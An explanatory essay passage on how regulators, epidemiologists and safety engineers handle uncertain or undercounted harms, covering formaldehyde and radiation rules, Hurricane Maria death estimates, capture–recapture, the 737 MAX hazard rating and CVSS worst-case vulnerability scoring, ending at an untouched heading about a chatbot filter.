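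Under the regulation, some uncertain contamination is scored high, although elsewhere it is scored low. When a laboratory analyses nuts in their shells for aflatoxins, it must assume that all the contamination is on the edible part. If a company can't justify its figure for how drying or processing changed the concentration of a contaminant, officials set that figure "with the objective of maximum protection of human health". The company can usually supply the missing information, so a cautious default gives it a reason to do so.

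### Recent changes in the United States

US regulators have begun to move away from some precautionary defaults. The 2025 order on "gold standard science", which discourages overly precautionary assumptions, has since been used to argue for changes to the assessment of formaldehyde and to radiation protection. The formaldehyde proposal changes the estimate of harm, while the radiation proposal largely keeps the estimate and changes what companies must do about it.

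Manufacturers use formaldehyde in composite wood and other building materials. It irritates the eyes and airways, and long-term exposure to high levels can cause cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) completed a risk evaluation in December 2024, then proposed to revise it a year later. EPA (2025) argued that limiting short-term irritation would also protect people from cancer, so a separate numerical estimate of the cancer risk was unnecessary. Chemical Processing's *EPA's Formaldehyde U-Turn Sparks Battle Over Science and Safety* reports that the proposal would nearly double the allowable exposure for irritation, to 0.3 parts per million. AIHA's *EPA Proposes Threshold for Formaldehyde Risk* (2025) reports that EPA would no longer consider some uses an unreasonable risk to workers.

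Supporters of the change argue that formaldehyde does its damage where it enters the body, and only above a certain concentration. An industry panel quoted in Woodworking Network's *EPA releases updated draft risk calculation for Formaldehyde* welcomed EPA's recognition of such a threshold and said the earlier evaluation could have led to needlessly strict rules. EPA says further peer review is unnecessary because it is following recommendations from several expert committees.

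California's health assessment office, OEHHA (2026), objected that the revision rested on no new science, dropped the linear cancer estimate and relied on irritation, which is subjective. It also objected to removing the uncertainty factor for differences between people. Without that factor, the limit is 0.3 parts per million, whereas a factor of 3 would lower it to 0.1. UCSF PRHE, a research programme at the University of California, San Francisco, argued that the new approach assumes zero cancer risk below the threshold and would severely underestimate the danger.

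EPA loses little by leaving out the cancer estimate if the threshold is real, but if it is not, some people will get cancer at permitted exposures and the revised evaluation will include no estimate of their risk. EPA could have published the linear estimate alongside its argument for a threshold, so that officials could see how much depended on that argument. The revision was a draft, with comments due by February 2026, and EPA's *Risk Evaluation for Formaldehyde* page lists the December 2024 version as final. The National Law Review reports that EPA intends to consider the draft when it writes the rule restricting formaldehyde.

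The radiation proposal began with an executive order of May 2025. As quoted by the American Institute of Physics, the order said that the linear model and the rule built on it "lack sound scientific basis". That rule requires companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), even when already within the legal limits. The NRC reconsidered both and found no alternative to the linear model with enough scientific support. It also concluded that the evidence does not currently justify a regulatory threshold for cancer. But it proposed to drop ALARA and instead specify which precautions companies must take as doses approach the limits.

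The NRC argues that "reasonably" has lost its meaning in practice, and that companies treat any available reduction as compulsory and often spend far more to avoid a given dose than the value set in the agency's own guidance. The agency expects the change to save the industry about $9.5 million a year. It also suggests that excessive caution, by holding back nuclear power, may do more harm than the radiation. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies in *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* that no level of exposure is safe. Pappas (2026) warns in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* that people living near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now.

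The main legal limits on dose would stay the same, but they clearly aren't what keeps workers' average dose so low. World Nuclear News puts the average for nuclear power station workers at 0.18 mSv a year, while the US limit for workers is 50 mSv. Doses would probably not rise anywhere near the limit, since the NRC would still require stricter precautions at higher doses and companies could keep their existing programmes. Both the savings and any extra exposure would therefore depend on how many companies choose to do less. The proposal would also raise a limit on radioactive releases, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

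The Department of Energy dropped ALARA in January 2026 without a direct replacement, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The NRC's version of the change was still a proposal in late July, when the agency expected to finish it "in the coming months" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*). In November the World Nuclear Association asked regulators worldwide for a practical cut-off below which they would take no further action. A regulator could adopt one without claiming that the risk below it is zero.

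## Epidemiology: null results and undercounted deaths

Toxicologists choose how much of a chemical each rat gets, but epidemiologists, who study disease in human populations, mostly work with exposures that nobody planned. Any two groups of people will also differ somewhat by chance. Epidemiologists therefore usually start from the null hypothesis, that the exposure has no effect, and ask whether the data are hard to reconcile with it.

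A significance test gives the probability, called the p-value, of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 5 percent. Someone who tests 100 harmless chemicals by this standard should still expect about five false alarms.

The chance of missing a real harm depends on a study's power, which is the probability of a significant result if there is an effect of a given size. The 5 percent rule doesn't limit that chance. Suppose a disease affects 1 percent of people, an exposure raises this to 1.5 percent, and researchers follow 1,000 exposed and 1,000 unexposed people. The power is about 17 percent, so roughly five out of six such studies would miss the effect. Reaching 80 percent, a common target, would take about 7,700 people in each group.

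If the smaller study found exactly the expected 15 cases against 10, the p-value would be about 0.3, and a manufacturer could truthfully announce that researchers had found no significant increase. But the best estimate would still be a 50 percent increase, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the risk ratio (the risk in the exposed group divided by the risk in the unexposed group) would run from 0.7 to 3.3. The data would fit an exposure that prevents a third of cases about as well as one that triples them. To support a claim of safety, the upper bound would have to be below any increase that matters. The same is true for death tolls, thresholds and null results in trials of AI assistance. *Design Issues in Small-Area Studies of Environment and Health* adds that even a small relative increase can mean many extra cases in a large population. If 10 million people had this exposure, it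 would cause 50,000 extra cases.

Low power can also exaggerate harm. The smaller study would need about ten extra cases to reach significance, instead of the expected five, so any significant increase it reported would be at least twice the true one. If journals published only the significant studies, readers would overestimate the risk.

### How random errors shrink an association

Researchers often have to infer who was exposed from job titles, old records or memory, and they put some people in the wrong group. Suppose that half of 2,000 people were exposed and that exposure raises the risk of a disease from 1 to 3 percent, a risk ratio of 3. Suppose also that the records correctly classify 80 percent of the exposed people (the sensitivity) and 80 percent of the unexposed (the specificity), and that the errors don't depend on who falls ill.

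The group recorded as exposed contains 800 people who were actually exposed, with 24 cases, and 200 who were not, with 2 cases. The group recorded as unexposed contains 200 people who were actually exposed, with 6 cases, and 800 who were not, with 8 cases.

| | True groups | Recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cases per 1,000 exposed | 30 | 26 |
| Cases per 1,000 unexposed | 10 | 14 |
| Risk ratio | 3.0 | 1.86 |
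| p-value | 0.001 | 0.055 |

All 40 cases are still in the data, but mixing the groups has made them more alike. Epidemiologists call this bias toward the null. Here it also turns a clear result into one that narrowly misses significance.

Correcting for such errors can change a conclusion. In *Effect of alcohol consumption on breast cancer*, the ordinary analysis gave an odds ratio of 1.05, with an interval of 0.57 to 1.91. (An odds ratio is close to a risk ratio when a disease is rare.) Allowing for random misclassification of drinking raised the estimate to between 1.8 and 2.3, depending on how the researchers modelled the error rates. The corrected estimates are only as reliable as those assumptions, and one of the new intervals ran from 1.2 to 11.8.

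Random misclassification of exposure makes a null result less informative, but it isn't evidence that the result conceals a harm. If the exposure does nothing, the exposed and unexposed groups have the same risk, and moving people between them at random leaves the risk ratio at 1.

Epidemiologists disagree about which kind of error is more common in their field. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* argues that studies with misclassified exposures tend to miss real effects. It responds to critics who worried more about confounding, in which another factor, such as smoking, accompanies the exposure and causes the disease. The critics cited a simulation in which confounding alone produced risk ratios of 1.5 to 2.0. Both concerns are reasonable, and a single ratio of 1.9 can't show which error occurred, since it could be a true 3 that misclassification has shrunk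 or a true 1 that confounding has inflated.

### When the rule fails

The bias can go the other way if the errors depend on who is ill. Patients looking for an explanation may remember exposures that healthy people forget. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* lists two further exceptions. One arises when people report their exposure and their health on the same questionnaire, because someone who overstates one may overstate the other. The other arises when there are more than two levels of exposure. If clerks record some heavily exposed workers as lightly exposed, light exposure will look more dangerous than it is.

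The rule also describes an average over many studies. *Lung cancer and diesel exhaust* cites a simulation in which individual studies sometimes overestimated the risk despite random misclassification, more often when the true effect was small.

Random misclassification exaggerates the effect in studies that compare whole towns instead of individuals, as *Bias magnification in ecologic studies* explains. Suppose 20 percent of people in one town and 60 percent in another are exposed, with the same risks and error rates as before. The errors leave the disease rates at 1.4 and 2.2 percent but change the recorded exposure to 32 and 56 percent, so the same difference in disease appears to come from a smaller difference in exposure. A straight line through the two towns gives a risk ratio of 11 instead of 3.

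These exceptions matter when researchers use the rule to argue that a harm is worse than it looks. *Addressing Critiques of the Evidence Linking Fluoride and Children's IQ* replies to commenters who said that urine tests had exaggerated the association. It argues that random measurement errors typically weaken an association, so the true one may be stronger. This inference is reasonable if the errors are random, but it does not address confounding.

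### Hurricane Maria: 64 deaths

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017, and by early December the official death count was 64. The governor later commissioned an independent study, *George Washington University's Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, which attributes the low figure mainly to officials' convention of counting only deaths the storm caused directly, such as drownings and deaths in collapsing buildings. A patient who died because a power cut stopped a dialysis machine would not have been counted.

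Missing paperwork lowered the count further. A forensic institute had to confirm every disaster death, so someone had to take the body to San Juan or an examiner had to travel to it, often over damaged roads. Most doctors had no training in certifying deaths after a disaster. Some told the researchers they were reluctant to name the hurricane as a cause because the judgement seemed subjective or they feared liability.

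The low count affected how politicians talked about the disaster. President Trump visited about two weeks after the storm, when officials had certified 16 deaths, and compared that number favourably with "a real catastrophe like Katrina", according to Claims Journal's *Study Says Hurricane Maria Far Deadlier Than Katrina* (2018).

The certification rules affected families more directly. To get help with funeral costs from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), they needed a death certificate or a signed statement from a licensed medical official attributing the death to the storm. Until January 2018, indirect deaths did not qualify, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Hill's *FEMA has approved 3 percent of requests for Puerto Rico funeral aid* reports that FEMA had approved 75 of 2,431 requests by the end of July 2018. By March 2019 it had approved 855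 of 2,403, or 36 percent. Some refusals were correct, because the applicants had no storm-related death to claim for. Since aid depended on individual certification, a better estimate of total deaths would not by itself have helped any family qualify.

### 2,975 and 4,645

The George Washington University team used records from 2010 to 2017 to predict how many people would have died without the storm, instead of trying to decide which deaths it had caused. They adjusted for age, sex, season, the wealth of each municipality, and the departures from the island that cut the population by about 8 percent between September and February. The registry recorded 16,608 deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, and the model predicted 13,633. Puerto Rico adopted the difference, 2,975 excess deaths, as the official toll in August 2018.

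A Harvard-led team had already published a higher figure in *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018). The government had stopped sharing its death records, so the team surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households with 9,522 members. The households reported 38 deaths between the storm and the end of the year. That is an annual rate of 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people, 62 percent above the official rate for the same months of 2016. Scaled up to the whole island, the difference comes to 4,645 excess deaths.

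| Method | Period | Deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official certification | To December 2017 | 64 | none |
| Registry and prediction | September–December 2017 | 2,098 | 1,872–2,315 |
| Registry and prediction | September 2017–February 2018 | 2,975 | 2,658–3,290 |
| Household survey | 20 September–31 December 2017 | 4,645 | 793–8,498 |

The two headline figures cover different periods. Over roughly the same months, the survey's estimate is more than twice the registry's, 4,645 against 2,098.

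The survey's interval is wide because the sample contained few deaths. At the 2016 death rate, the sample would have included about 23 deaths after the storm. The estimate rests on the roughly 15 deaths above that number, each of which represents about 320 on the island. Harvard FXB Center's *Hurricane Maria Mortality Study FAQ* (2018) acknowledges that the researchers did not know exactly how many people had died, and says they would use a larger sample if they could repeat the work. Sherman (2018), in *Fact-checking the death toll estimates from Hurricane Maria in Puerto Rico*, found more than 100 news articles with 4,645 or 4,600 in the headline, but far fewer that gave the range.

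The biostatistician Donald Berry also objected to the method, telling Sherman that the team had compared official records for 2016 with interviews for 2017. The survey's own data support this concern. Households reported only 18 deaths between January and the storm, an annual rate of about 2.6 per 1,000, when the official rate was nearly 9. Kishore and colleagues thought it unlikely that people would misreport a death in their own household, but the count for the earlier months was clearly too low. The estimate for the later months could still be sound if families forgot the earlier deaths, but it would be too high if they remembered those deaths and placed them after the storm.

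The death registry suggests that the survey's estimate of 4,645 excess deaths was too high. The survey's rate implies about 12,100 deaths in the 102 days after the storm, but officials registered only 11,375 from September through December, a period that includes nearly three weeks before the storm. Kishore and colleagues had called 4,645 "likely to be conservative", meaning too low. They reasoned that the survey missed deaths among people who lived alone, because nobody was left to interview, and adjusting for this raised the estimate to 5,740. They were right about that bias, but other errors could still have made the estimate too high overall.

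The survey still gave strong evidence against the official count of 64, because even the bottom of its interval was 12 times as high. But it could easily have failed to find a significant increase. The researchers had planned the sample to detect a 50 percent rise in mortality, while the later registry study put the rise at 23 percent for September to December. A rise of that size would have produced about 29 deaths in the sample and an interval from roughly −1,600 to 5,100. The team would then have had to report no significant increase in deaths after a hurricane that probably killed about 2,000 people by the end of the year.

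The figure of 2,975 has weaknesses too. Spagat and van Weezel (2020), in *Excess deaths and Hurricane María*, cite a result of 1,191 from a later journal article by the team that produced the 2,975 figure, and describe it as allowing for migration. But the original report gives 2,975 for that scenario, so 1,191 is presumably the result without the allowance. If so, the choice of population matters far more than the published intervals suggest, and allowing for migration would have cut the expected deaths by about 12 percent. That seems a lot, since the population fell by only 8 percent and the people who left were mostly young.

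Spagat and van Weezel's own estimate was 910 excess deaths for September and October, with an interval of 440 to 1,390. As a check, they applied their method to the months of 2017 before the storm. They found nothing comparable from February to August, but January had about 300 more deaths than usual. An excess of that size can evidently arise without a hurricane, though September and October each had over 550 more deaths than the average of earlier years.

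In *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria*, Cowan, Zavala and colleagues (2025) counted 1,650 more deaths from mid-September to March than in the same period a year earlier. That comparison ignores the fall in population, so it probably understates the toll. They also cite a review that put the toll at 3,000 to 3,500 after allowing for people who left. The number is still in dispute, but all these estimates are many times higher than the initial official count of 64.

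Puerto Rico has since changed some of its practices. *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* reports that the health department now requires doctors to train in certifying hurricane deaths. *Estimating and Characterizing COVID-19 Deaths, Puerto Rico, March–July 2020* (Azofeifa, Valencia and colleagues, 2021) gives a lower bound based on confirmed and probable deaths and an upper bound based on excess deaths.

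### Estimating the cases that nobody listed

An excess-death calculation needs a good record of all deaths and a predictable baseline. When epidemiologists lack these, they can sometimes estimate how many cases they have missed by comparing two incomplete lists. This method is called capture–recapture, after the way biologists count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch.

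Suppose one list has 40 cases, another has 30, and 10 cases are on both. Together they record 60 different cases (40 + 30 − 10). The second list contains 10 of the 40 cases on the first, or a quarter. If it also contains a quarter of all cases, its 30 cases imply a total of 120:

estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120

About half of the cases are therefore on neither list. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. A small-sample version of the formula, which *Analysis of death causes of residents in poverty-stricken Areas in 2020* applies to deaths in a Chinese prefecture, gives about 115, with a usual 95 percent interval of about 70 to 160.

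The calculation assumes that being on one list doesn't make a case more likely to be on the other. Lists built from the same news coverage break this assumption. Suppose there are 120 cases and journalists report 60 of them. One database's editors find 40 of the reported cases and another's find 30. If the two teams choose independently from the news, about 20 cases will be on both lists, and the formula gives 40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60. This estimate counts only the cases in the news and misses the other 60. The overlap between AI incident databases would therefore be little help in estimating unreported self-harm.

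Researchers therefore look for lists compiled in different ways. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* (Carter, Williams and colleagues, 2011) used records from civil registries, health services and parish churches. The civil and health records depended on each other, so the researchers merged them and compared the result with the church records. *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics* (Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues, 2017) compared death certificates with lists compiled from news reports. In a correction, Feldman and colleagues note that another analysis, which allowed for dependence between lists, produced a higher estimate of 1,250 deaths a year. That analysis used different data, so dependence may not be the only reason its estimate was higher.

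Errors in the lists can push the estimate up instead. If misspelled names hid four of the ten matches in the first example, the estimate would rise from 120 to 200. Lists can also contain duplicates and false entries. *Using Community Informants to Estimate Maternal Mortality in a Rural District* describes a project in Pakistan that collected reports of women's deaths from health workers, religious leaders and other networks. When the researchers interviewed relatives, they found 97 duplicates and 167 deaths from outside the study period. Capture–recapture can show that a count is probably too low, but someone still has to check the cases.

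### Acting on suspicion

Epidemiologists sometimes recommend action before the evidence is conclusive. Austin Bradford Hill, a statistician who helped show that smoking causes lung cancer, ended a 1965 lecture on causation by saying that all scientific work is incomplete. He argued that this does not entitle anyone to ignore what is already known or to postpone the action it seems to require.

Hill wanted the standard of proof to vary with the consequences of a mistake. He thought slight evidence might be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, and fair evidence enough to replace a suspect oil in a workplace. But he would have required very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or foods they enjoyed.

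The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, publishes warnings without estimating the size of the risk. It classifies agents by how strong the evidence is that they can cause cancer: carcinogenic to humans (Group 1), probably carcinogenic (2A), possibly carcinogenic (2B) or not classifiable (3). Processed meat and tobacco smoke are both in Group 1, though tobacco kills far more people, so reading the groups as harm scores is badly misleading. The scheme does distinguish a lack of evidence from safety, because an agent with too little evidence goes into Group 3 instead of getting a label such as "negligible".

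Drug regulators go further and collect unproven individual reports. Many of their systems date from the years after thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which began in 1964, asks doctors to report suspected reactions. In the United States, drug companies must report serious, unexpected reactions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within 15 days, whether or not they believe the drug was responsible. Filing a report does not count as an admission that it was.

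Analysts then look for patterns, such as liver failure appearing in 5 percent of the reports about one drug but 1 percent of those about other drugs. As with trends in incident counts, the comparison can still be useful despite heavy under-reporting if it is equally heavy for every drug, but publicity about one drug can distort it. Regulators therefore use the reports to decide what to investigate, not to count injuries.

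The harm from false alarms is easy to underestimate, even in a case like Hill's first example. In 1983 the manufacturer of Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, withdrew it from the US market amid lawsuits claiming that it caused birth defects. Large studies found no such effect, and birth defects did not become less common after the withdrawal, but more women went to hospital with severe vomiting. The FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013. Systems for reporting drug reactions could not have recorded the harm to women who went without the drug during those 30 years, because doctors file reports about medicines that patients have taken.

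## Safety engineering: rating unknown hazards at their worst

Engineers usually rate a hazard before a product is in use, when there are no injuries to count. They judge how bad an accident could be and how likely it is, and the two ratings together determine how much work they must do to prevent it. If they rate the severity too low, they may skip the analysis that would have revealed the mistake.

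### From a rating to a workload

A typical scheme is the US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, which rates severity from negligible to catastrophic. Suppose a robot arm could occasionally hit a worker. If the worst result is a few lost working days, the risk is medium and a programme manager can accept it. If the blow could kill, the risk is high and a much more senior official must decide. Severity also affects how thoroughly engineers must check software. For the most critical class, they analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code and run in-depth tests. For the least critical safety-related class, they only run tests.

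MIL-STD-882E classes a hazard as catastrophic if it could kill, and engineers must "identify the potential for death or injury", as AcqNotes' *Risk & Safety Management* words it. This pushes doubtful cases into the higher severity category, though the standard has no explicit rule for choosing between two categories. Almost any machine could kill someone in some imaginable accident, so the standard relies on the likelihood rating to keep far-fetched accidents from dominating the assessment. Missing evidence also raises the assessed risk, because a team that doesn't finish the required work on the most critical software must record that software's contribution to risk as high.

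ISO 26262, the standard for electronics in road vehicles, has a clearer rule for uncertain ratings. Engineers rate how badly a fault could hurt people, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily a driver could keep control. The three ratings together give a level from A to D, and D requires the most rigorous work. Under a note in the standard, engineers who have reasonable doubt about any of the ratings should choose the higher one. For a fault that arises in everyday driving and is hard to control, changing the severity rating from "survival probable" to "survival uncertain" raises the level from C to D.

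Aircraft certification guidance ties each severity class to a maximum probability.

| Rating | Typical worst effect | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much higher crew workload, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people on board | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion, and no single failure may cause it |

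When the effect of a failure isn't obvious, engineers are expected to support the rating with evidence, such as a simulator test. How much protection this gives depends on how realistic the test is.

### The 737 MAX: a rating that depended on the pilots

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. MCAS acted on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

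Indonesia's accident investigators reported in 2019 that Boeing had rated unintended MCAS movement as "major" in normal flight. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice the nose dropping and correct it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail surface as MCAS would. But Boeing had not simulated the sensor failure that could set off MCAS, shake the control column, and trigger airspeed and altitude warnings. The pilots on the accident flights faced all of this at once and did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

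Boeing also had a reason to doubt the assumption. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had found the result catastrophic.

The Indonesian investigators explained that a "major" rating did not require two more rigorous analyses. A failure modes and effects analysis traces what happens if each component fails. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. A "hazardous" rating would have required both, and they would probably have drawn attention to the reliance on a single sensor. A "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out any design in which one sensor failure could cause the catastrophe.

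Boeing's engineers made an assumption, rather than leaving a box blank or entering a default value, but they tested it under conditions that made the pilots' task too easy. A rule to choose the higher rating when in doubt helps only if engineers recognise their doubt. The slow response in 2012 should have made them doubt their assumption.

### Software flaws with missing details

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by the standards agency NIST, lists software flaws that attackers could exploit and scores their severity from 0 to 10. Under the rule in NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, analysts who lack details assign values "using a worst case scenario approach", so a flaw published with no details scores 10.0. The MIT tracker, by contrast, rates unreported harm as negligible.

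The score comes from eight ratings under a common standard, CVSS. For an attack that stays within one security boundary, version 3.1 of the standard adds two parts and rounds up to one decimal place:

score = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + ease of attack

C, I and A stand for the loss of confidentiality, integrity (whether data can be trusted) and availability. Each is 0.56 for a high loss, 0.22 for a low one and 0 for none. The score for ease of attack reaches 3.89 if anyone on the internet could carry out the attack without the victim's help, and falls to 2.84 if the attacker needs an ordinary user account.

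Flaw CVE-2025-10595 is of that second kind. VulDB, a private vulnerability database, rated all three losses low, which gives a score of 6.3 (3.37 + 2.84, rounded up). NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulDB as of 09/24/2025* (2025) shows that the government analyst raised all three to high, for a score of 8.8. The analyst's reason for confidentiality was "No limiting factors for confidentiality listed", and the other two reasons had the same form. The analyst raised the ratings because nothing in the description ruled out greater damage, without having found evidence of it.

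VulDB's moderators also normally "assume the worst which might happen in a real-world scenario", according to its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. But they choose lower ratings when the worst outcome would require unusual behaviour, such as an administrator browsing unsafe websites. Two assessors who both assume the worst can therefore give different scores, if one rates the worst realistic outcome and the other rates the worst outcome that nobody has ruled out.

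Rating unknowns at their worst can raise a score greatly. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 08/19/2026* (2026) includes flaw CVE-2026-56372, which the security company VulnCheck had rated as a local attack with a slight effect on availability, for a score of 3.3, or "low". NVD's analyst changed four of the eight ratings, each time because the description lacked information, which raised the score to 9.1, or "critical".

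But NVD's analysts don't always choose the higher rating when in doubt. One rating, called scope, records whether an attack can cross a security boundary and affect other systems. When this is unclear, they often enter "unchanged", which lowers the score. For CVE-2026-60104, they lowered the scope rating and raised the availability rating, both for lack of evidence, and the score fell from 8.7 to 8.0. If they treated scope this way, a flaw with no details at all would score 9.8 instead of the 10.0 in the written rule, though both scores are "critical".

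### Why a vendor might say more

A vendor can often lower a worst-case score by publishing details. Suppose an attacker must already be an administrator and can't reach beyond the vulnerable software. An accurate score is then 7.2, even if the attack does complete damage to that software. If the vendor publishes nothing, the vulnerability gets 10.0, and customers may drop other work to install the patch.

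The incentive doesn't work when an accurate score would be 10.0 anyway, because the vendor gains nothing by explaining the flaw. A vendor may also have a good reason to wait before publishing details, since they can help attackers before customers have installed a patch.

Vendors' behaviour gives only weak evidence that the incentive works. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities*, Zhang, Massacci and Zhang (2026) found that some organisations publish explanations for unusual ratings, such as why an attack is difficult, but seldom for ordinary ones. Explaining that an attack is difficult lowers the score, which is what we would expect if the incentive worked. But the same organisations also explain why an attack crosses a security boundary, which raises the score, so they may be explaining whatever is unusual.

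Many descriptions contain too little information for an outsider to reproduce the vendor's score. Zhang and colleagues found 291 groups of Microsoft flaws in which every flaw had exactly the same description. In 207 of these groups, Microsoft had given the flaws different ratings. The descriptions came from templates, and adding the type of flaw and the affected product explained many of the differences in rating.

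### Do vendors score their own flaws low?

*When the Referee Stops Blowing the Whistle*, a blog post by Greenbone, which sells vulnerability scanning, argues that vendors rate flaws in their own products "conservatively", meaning low. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) reports that NIST officials also suspected bias in submitted scores but offered no evidence of it.

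Zhang and colleagues compared about 44,000 flaws that both NVD and the submitting organisation had rated by January 2025. The scores differed in 61 percent of cases. In those cases, vendors scored an estimated 0.3 points lower than NVD, though longer descriptions reduce the gap slightly. They report that vendors who disagree with NVD tend to score 1.2 points higher, which would count against the suspicion of bias, but that figure compares vendors with other submitters. The difference from NVD also includes the equation's constant of −1.48, which gives −1.48 + 1.19, or about −0.3. Security researchers scored an estimated 2.6 points lower than NVD, or 1.8 if they published their score first.

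Security researchers don't sell the flawed products and have no obvious reason to play the flaws down, yet their scores were much further below NVD's than vendors' scores were. NVD's worst-case defaults therefore probably explain more of the gap than vendors' self-interest does. Some vendors may still underrate their flaws without it showing in the average. A vendor may also score a flaw lower because it has information that NVD lacks.

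Scoring is also inconsistent when nobody has a stake in the result. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General had its own cybersecurity specialists score 69 flaws, with two specialists scoring each one. They agreed on all eight ratings for only 8 flaws. Matching on all eight is a strict test, since two people who agreed on each rating 76 percent of the time, independently of the other ratings, would do so only about 12 percent of the time. In NVD's comparisons of 40 flaws per submitter, analysts agreed with 82 percent of VulnCheck's individual ratings and 64 percent of VulDB's. NIST replied that its own analysts get several months of training and that it double-checks all scores.

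### Whether the worst-case rule survives in 2026

NVD still scores flaws high when information is missing, but it now scores far fewer flaws itself. In its August 2026 comparison with VulnCheck, NVD repeatedly explains that an analyst chose the most exposed form of attack "due to lack of available Information". Its analysts also told Zhang and colleagues that they may have to assume the worst when important details are missing.

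In April 2026, NIST (2026) announced that it would stop routinely scoring software flaws that submitters had already scored. Submissions had grown by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, and the agency could not keep up. It now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting and to flaws in critical software or software the federal government uses, according to Recorded Future's *NIST Stopped Scoring Most CVEs* (2026). NIST told the Inspector General that it may still step in if a submitted score is clearly inconsistent with the standard or with public information. Anyone can also ask it to score a particular flaw.

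This weakens the incentive to disclose. A vendor can now publish a score of 5.0 with a vague description, which makes it harder to show that the score is wrong, and NVD will usually leave that score in place. CISA, another federal agency, has been supplying many of the scores that submitters leave out. If neither agency scores a flaw, the score stays blank, and a security team whose software looks only for scores of 7 or above would miss it, just as it would miss a flaw with a low score.

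The change also makes agreement harder to measure. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of submitters that typically differed from NVD on at least one rating fell from 48 percent before February 2025 to 16 percent afterwards. They suggest that better descriptions explain the drop, and very short descriptions did become much rarer. But when only the submitter scored a flaw, their measure counts that as agreement. NIST had already begun accepting submitted scores without adding its own in June 2025, so some of the apparent agreement probably comes from flaws that NIST did not score.

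### What it costs to assume the worst

Worst-case scores can make it hard to tell the most urgent problems from the unknown ones. Suppose a team learns of 100 flaws in a month. Seventy are well documented, of which ten are critical and 60 are mild. The other 30 have no details, and three of them are also critical, but nobody knows which. Worst-case scoring would rate 40 flaws as critical, and the team has time to fix 15.

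If all 30 unknown flaws are rated critical, the team has 40 flaws that look equally urgent. Choosing 15 at random would fix about five of the 13 that are truly critical (15 × 13 ÷ 40). If the unknown flaws had their own label, the team could fix the ten known critical flaws first and then five of the unknowns, which would fix 10.5 critical flaws on average. If the unknowns were rated mild instead, a team that fixed only flaws rated critical would leave the three critical ones among them in place, however much time it had.

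A single worst-case score can't suit every user. Zhang and colleagues point out that some versions of Linux have a security feature, on by default, that makes certain flaws harder to exploit. The maintainers of those versions can reasonably score these flaws lower than the National Vulnerability Database does, and a user who follows the database's score may rush to fix a flaw that poses little danger on their own machine.

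Stacked margins are another drawback, which nuclear engineers address with a method called best estimate plus uncertainty. Suppose a reactor loses its cooling water. US rules limit the temperature of the metal around the fuel to 2,200 °F, or about 1,204 °C. Engineers calculate a best estimate of 900 °C, but four independent uncertainties could each add 75 °C at their 95th percentile. Setting all four to those values at once gives 1,200 °C, just below the limit. If the errors are bell-shaped and add together, the 95th percentile of the total is 900 + 75 × √4, or 1,050 °C.

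Regulators originally required cautious inputs. For example, engineers had to assume 20 percent more heat from radioactive decay than the reference standard at the time. Since 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has also accepted realistic calculations if companies account for the uncertainty and show a high probability of staying within the limits. A common method is to run the computer model 59 times with inputs drawn at random from their plausible ranges, then report the highest temperature. The chance that all 59 results fall below the true 95th percentile is 0.95^59, or just under 5 percent, so engineers can be 95 percent confident that the highest result is at or above that percentile.

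The reported temperature is still a high estimate, but engineers know roughly how high. The method can also avoid a problem with worst-case inputs, which is that an assumption that is pessimistic about one danger may be optimistic about another. For instance, assuming that emergency pumps deliver little water raises the estimated fuel temperature but understates the risk that a rush of cold water will crack the reactor vessel.

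The best-estimate-plus-uncertainty method needs a good model and evidence about the inputs. An NVD analyst with a one-line description has neither, so they can only assign a default or an "unknown" label. A poor model can also give false confidence. For example, if Boeing had run its simulation 59 times without the extra alarms, all 59 results would have been wrong for the same reason.

### A chatbot filter that assumes a crisis

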